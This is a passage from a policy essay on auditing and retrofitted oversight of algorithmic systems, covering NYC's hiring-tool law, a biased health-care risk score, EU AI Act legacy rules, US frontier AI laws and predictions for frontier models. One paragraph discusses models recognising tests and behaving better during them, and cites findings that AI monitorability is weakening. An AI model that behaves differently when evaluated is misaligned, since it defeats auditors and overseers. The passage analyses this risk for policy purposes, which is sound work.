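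Repairing a system preserves what it does well, but someone has to keep checking it, because the next version can undo the repair. Withdrawing a system is easier to verify, but it can end an investigation too early, as in Sweden, where the agency is already piloting another risk profile.

Only the Dutch and Australian governments paid redress on a large scale. They had taken money from people they could identify, and a court or regulator had found the practice unlawful. The applicants Upstart refused and the people who missed Meta's ads had lost an opportunity, which is much harder to put a price on. The groups that negotiated with Upstart also needed its cooperation, and they might have lost the agreement if they had demanded that it reopen years of refusals.

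Credit reporting fits this explanation worst. A borrower with a wrong entry is identifiable, and a lender could often calculate the extra interest she paid. Yet companies almost never pay money in response to a credit reporting complaint. Most of these losses are probably too small to justify a lawsuit, and a complaint doesn't oblige the lender to calculate them.

Redress also requires good records, and duties to keep them have side effects. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. At least 19 said their organisation had added record-keeping to a system already in use. Record-keeping had changed 58 of the organisations, 50 of them for the better. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues altering data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back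 after the audit.

The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and described their own workplaces, so these figures are rough. Still, the figures suggest that auditors should prefer automatic logs to forms that staff fill in, although logs can create privacy problems.

### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of these patterns. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to have them independently audited every year and publish a summary of the results.

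*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* considers only the 267 of those employers that had open jobs within the city's jurisdiction and reports that about 5% of them had posted an audit.

A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. It can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Federal agencies could similarly decide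 for themselves that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

The published audits are also hard to interpret. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.80. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish such a result and keep using the tool.

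In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, which can reverse the result. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and half of the comparison group. The ratio of selection rates is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Now suppose another 50 applicants, whose race was not recorded, also belong to the first group. If the tool rejected all 50, the group's selection rate is 40 out of 150, and the ratio falls to 0.53. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to 1.20.

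Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belong to whichever group is being examined, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.80. That assumption is unrealistic. If the missing applicants had the same racial and sex mix as the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

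The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement. Acceptance alone is weak evidence of change, because the Australian department accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations but still continued Robodebt.

New York mostly fits the patterns: employers chose their auditors and decided whether the law applied to them, nobody set a target, and the law mainly produced paperwork. But Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement. The published audits can't show this effect because an employer that drops its tool has no audit to publish.

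### A health-care algorithm repaired without a lawsuit

US hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large hospital. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum.

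The software predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting care. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

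A check of whether the software did its stated job would have missed the problem, because the software predicted costs accurately for both groups. The researchers found the problem because they had the predictions, the data behind them and the patients' later health records. Doctors had a say in enrolment, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing data and training method but had the model predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

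The hospital case is the strongest evidence that change does not require legal power. Nobody had sued the manufacturer, and the researchers worked with it unpaid. But the repair was probably cheap, since it reused most of the existing model, and hospitals wanted to find the patients who needed help. By contrast, Upstart's fairer model would have cost its lenders and investors some profit. Legal power may matter most when a repair costs the operator or its customers money.

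The 84% result comes from past records. In the 2019 paper, adding the improvement to a later version of the product is still a goal, so the paper doesn't show that any patient's care changed. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the researchers have since replicated the finding with other partners and worked with dozens of organisations, most of which it doesn't name.

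### How far nine cases can support a general claim

Few outsiders would know if those unnamed organisations repaired their algorithms, or if a bank found a gap before an update and fixed it. Journalists and lawyers mostly pursue failures, so well-known cases probably make operators look more stubborn than they usually are.

Other omissions could make things look better than they are, because a system that nobody has examined has no first measurement and can't appear in the table, however long it has been in use. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Because of these omissions, an average delay calculated from the table could be too long or too short.

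Cases that start with complaints have a further bias. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems such as poor street conditions to a city hotline. If the same is true of algorithms, the people with the most to complain about may be missing from the record. Complaints are still useful. For example, complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. A regulator could supplement complaints by auditing some systems at random.

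The effects of the conditions are also hard to separate. Meta had numerical targets, a court and a government-approved reviewer, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and eight cases can cover at most half of them. The cases also come from different countries and involve very different harms.

These nine cases were chosen because they became known, so they can't show how often retrofitted oversight works. A single case can still disprove a sweeping claim, such as that deep access guarantees a fairer model.

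## What the cases predict for frontier models in existing infrastructure

The nine cases show some of the ways late oversight goes wrong. Several of these problems should also affect frontier models, though they differ from older systems in ways that both hinder and help auditors.

### What makes frontier models harder to check

A fault in the Dutch or Swedish risk score stayed within one agency, but a fault in a frontier model can affect thousands of products. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a reliable person who applies to all three has a one-in-8,000 chance of three refusals. If all three rely on the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each, the chance is one in 20.

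Updating one product can also make others perform worse, even if nobody has changed them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one program scores the risk to surgical patients and two others use that score, one to suggest anaesthetic doses and one to set the alarm levels on the ward. If the first program's vendor updates it to be more accurate, the other two may perform worse because their vendors tested them with the old scores. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its project had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

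A frontier model often makes no decision that an auditor could count. For example, a benefits officer might ask an assistant to summarise a 60-page file, get a summary that omits a doctor's letter, and refuse the claim. The records would show only the officer's decision, so an auditor couldn't calculate an approval rate for the model. The auditor would instead have to give the assistant pairs of files that differ in one detail, such as the claimant's name, and find out whether the summaries lead officers to different decisions.

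Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company trains the model, another adds instructions and sells the product, and an office runs it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants takes on the legal duties of a provider, even if it can't look inside the model. CERRE finds it much less clear what happens if personnel staff use the general assistant to compare candidates, or if an AI agent does so without being assigned the task.

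Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but a model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

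### What makes them easier to check

Only a few companies make frontier models, so a regulator can identify them all, whereas nobody knows how many employers New York's hiring law covers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also correct a fault for all its users at once. But new faults spread just as quickly, and the correction doesn't reach customers who run a downloaded copy or stay on an older version.

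Auditors may be able to rerun past cases that involved a model, which is impossible with a Dutch home visit from 2014. If an office has kept the documents and instructions it gave the model, an auditor can run ten thousand old cases again with one detail changed. The office has to store sensitive files for years, and the maker has to keep the old version of the model available. Makers regularly retire their models, so an office that wants this option should secure continued access in the contract before it starts using the model.

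AI can do some of the auditor's work as well. The Dutch student grants agency handled objections on paper, which made it hard to look for patterns, but a model could now read scans of them all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that a company considers too sensitive to show auditors directly. The auditor would need to check the results carefully, especially if the audited company supplied the model. A model may also miss a fault that it shares with the one it is checking.

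### The EU's rules for systems already in use

The AI Act sets requirements for the data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. General-purpose models, which include frontier models, have separate duties. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements and changed the legacy clauses. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

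| Type of system | Counts as legacy if on the market or in use before | Has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
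| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates, depending on the type | By 2 August 2030, even without a change |
| AI in the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026, with the duty to mark their output as artificial |

The Act's outright bans apply to old systems as well.

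Makers of newer general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the July amendment didn't postpone them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies. It can demand documents, request access to a model and its source code, and appoint independent experts to test the model. The law entitles it to better access than most of the auditors in the nine cases had.

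The clause on high-risk systems is much more generous. Lawmakers postponed the requirements by 16 months because the technical standards weren't ready. Official guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also due in February 2026, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until May, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The cut-off for legacy systems moved along with the requirements, so a hiring tool launched during those 16 months now counts as legacy.

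The exemption also covers later copies. If a vendor sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can sell the same tool to new employers in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design hasn't changed significantly. A benefits agency's risk score has a final compliance deadline in 2030, but a private bank's credit model has none.

### What counts as a significant change

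The European Commission's *Recital 177*, part of the Act's preamble, treats a significant change as essentially the same as a "substantial modification". The Act uses that term for a change that the system's original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check a high-risk system has to pass before it goes on the market. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of substantial modifications. Changes a system makes by continuing to learn don't count if the provider planned for them in the assessment.

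CERRE applies this test to a hiring tool and finds several doubtful cases. The employer might retrain the tool on the past year's applications, change the weights in the score or lower the cutoff for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether any of these changes meets the test depends on what the original assessment anticipated, so vendors have a reason to define the assessment's scope broadly.

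A legacy system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, which leaves nothing to compare the change with. Regulators would need another baseline, such as how the system worked on the cut-off date, which they could use only if the operator had kept records of it.

The exemption also gives companies a reason to leave old systems alone. A lender that finds its model unfair and redesigns it may have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while a lender that does nothing stays exempt. Products based on frontier models will probably lose the exemption sooner, because companies keep replacing the models, but only if regulators count a replacement as a significant change.

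The July amendment removed one obstacle to audits. Swedish agencies had been unsure how to look for ethnic discrimination without breaking data protection rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), one of the main changes is a wider legal basis for detecting bias. Operators of high-risk systems, and companies with other AI systems, may now use data on characteristics such as ethnicity for this purpose if no other data will do. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. An operator can therefore test its own system more easily, but an outside auditor may still have trouble getting the data.

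### State laws and proposals for frontier audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

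These laws would have made little difference in the nine cases. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biased loan model or thousands of false benefit debts wouldn't qualify, even if a frontier model had produced them.

In September 2026, California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A bill, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). Other states may copy what works, and Singer, Bateman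 and colleagues expect California's choices to influence AI governance around the world (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers further bills, executive actions and industry plans. OpenAI has endorsed one measure that would require independent safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But X also had an independent auditor and was free to hire a different one after a critical report, so the terms of an audit matter more than the principle of requiring one. The federal government also has a new process for advanced AI, though many of its details are confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

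The most detailed proposal, by Brundage and colleagues, accompanied the launch of the audit institute AVERI (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026) and defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they get more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

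The proposal would also deal with several problems from the earlier cases. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor, staff would have to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and a separate body would supervise the auditors. The main gap is that the audits would focus on the companies that develop the models, so even an excellent audit wouldn't show whether a benefits office misreads a model's summaries.

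### Relying on existing sector rules

Another option is to leave much of the work to existing regulators, such as those for banks, medicine or employment. Their rules apply to a decision whatever tool produced it. Robodebt was illegal under social security law, and would have been just as illegal if clerks had averaged the incomes by hand. Similarly, a lender can't avoid the rules on refusing loans by arguing that its software isn't high-risk AI.

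Sector regulators also know the industries they oversee, and may already have practical rules for software. CERRE cites European guidance on medical devices that gives examples of significant and minor software changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. The July amendment moved the EU further toward sector regulation. Most of the AI Act's requirements for machines will move into machinery law by August 2028, and the Commission can limit the Act's duties for some other products if the rules for those products protect people equally well.

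The first argument against relying on existing law is that it already prohibited most of the worst conduct in the nine cases, yet Robodebt ran for more than four years and the Dutch profile for eleven. Governments can also stop enforcing a sector rule, as US federal agencies have done with disparate impact in lending. A general assistant may not belong to any sector, and few sector regulators have the staff to test a frontier model. Each regulator also sees only how a model is used in its own sector. If a model misreads foreign diplomas, an employment regulator might notice it in hiring while nobody checks university admissions.

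Sector rules are better at establishing whether a decision was lawful and what the operator owes the person it harmed. But most sector regulators can investigate only the companies that use the model, so somebody also needs the power to investigate its maker.

Financial regulators have gone furthest in closing this gap. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the European supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical if many financial firms depend on it. They can then demand information from the supplier, inspect its premises, make recommendations and fine it daily if it refuses to cooperate. They can't force it to follow the recommendations, but as a last resort national regulators can order banks to stop using the service. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon,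 Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly makes frontier models. The UK's financial regulators have similar powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates.

These rules are mainly about outages, cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers. A model that treats applicants unfairly but is always available wouldn't necessarily concern anyone enforcing them. Still, they show how a regulator can reach a supplier that has no direct dealings with the public.

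### Six predictions

Each of these predictions extends something that happened in an earlier case. The last column gives a result that would count against the prediction by the end of 2029.

| Prediction | Earlier case | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Audits will often describe a model that the company has already replaced | Upstart | Most audits cover the version in use on the day they are published |
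| Operators will label uses as exempt to avoid duties | US federal agencies | Regulators' random checks find that nearly all exempt uses deserve the label |
| Auditors will check documents where no measurable standard exists | EU social media feeds | Most audits of social harms report test results against limits the company didn't set |
| Replacing a model will take months where other software depends on it | The Pentagon's use of Claude | Several large operators replace a model in important systems within a month, including new tests |
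| Operators will seldom put past harm right | Upstart, Sweden and Meta | Several operators re-run old cases after finding a fault and pay people without a court order |
| Regulators will deal with a shared fault one operator at a time | Robodebt's tribunal rulings | A fault at one operator regularly leads to checks at others that use the same model |

The safest prediction is that audits will be out of date by the time they are published. The first audit of ChatGPT under the EU's platform law probably won't be public until 2028, and OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced its current models by then. Automation could prove the prediction wrong, because an auditor can run the same tests on every new version. Brundage and colleagues propose such continuous monitoring, along with a review after each major release. It would work well for checking the model's answers, but finding out how caseworkers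 use those answers would still take time.

Relabelling could be less common in Europe than in the US. European authorities can overrule a provider that exempts its own system from the AI Act's requirements, and Osborne Clarke's text includes fines for misclassifying a system to avoid them. US agencies faced no comparable penalty. The exemption covers listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a preparatory task. This resembles the American test of whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, and a tool that summarises files could escape under either. Proving a company's motive may be hard when the boundary is this vague, and there will be no European evidence until the requirements apply in December 2027.

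Auditors of frontier models may do more testing than auditors of feeds did, because developers already use many numerical tests of skills such as programming or hacking. But there is no agreed limit on how much a summary may leave out or how often a chatbot may miss signs of distress. For such harms, early evidence suggests that oversight will take the form of paperwork. The state laws require companies to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems for listed uses carry out their own conformity assessment. According to the European Union's amendment, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems among these.

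Removal was quick for civilian agencies that used Claude mainly as a separate tool, while the Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace it. Competing models accept the same kinds of text, so a company can design its software to switch between them, which could make later removals much faster. But instructions that work well with one model may fail with another, so somebody has to repeat the tests after a switch. Banks will be worth watching because EU law requires them to have exit plans for suppliers of critical services.

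Stored text should make redress easier, since an operator could search its files for the people a fault affected. But finding them doesn't create a duty to compensate them. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions and a right to complain, but no compensation scheme. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers only products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can use it to claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for a job or loan they didn't get.

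The prediction about shared faults is the most speculative. Tribunal rulings against Robodebt helped only the people who had appealed. A frontier model's maker could instead correct a fault for everyone, but other operators might never learn that they had made bad decisions before the correction. Under the AI Act, companies that build on a model can complain about its maker to the Commission's AI Office, and a scientific panel can warn the office of a risk across the EU. The Commission's main powers to follow up these complaints and warnings date only from August 2026, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how well this system works.
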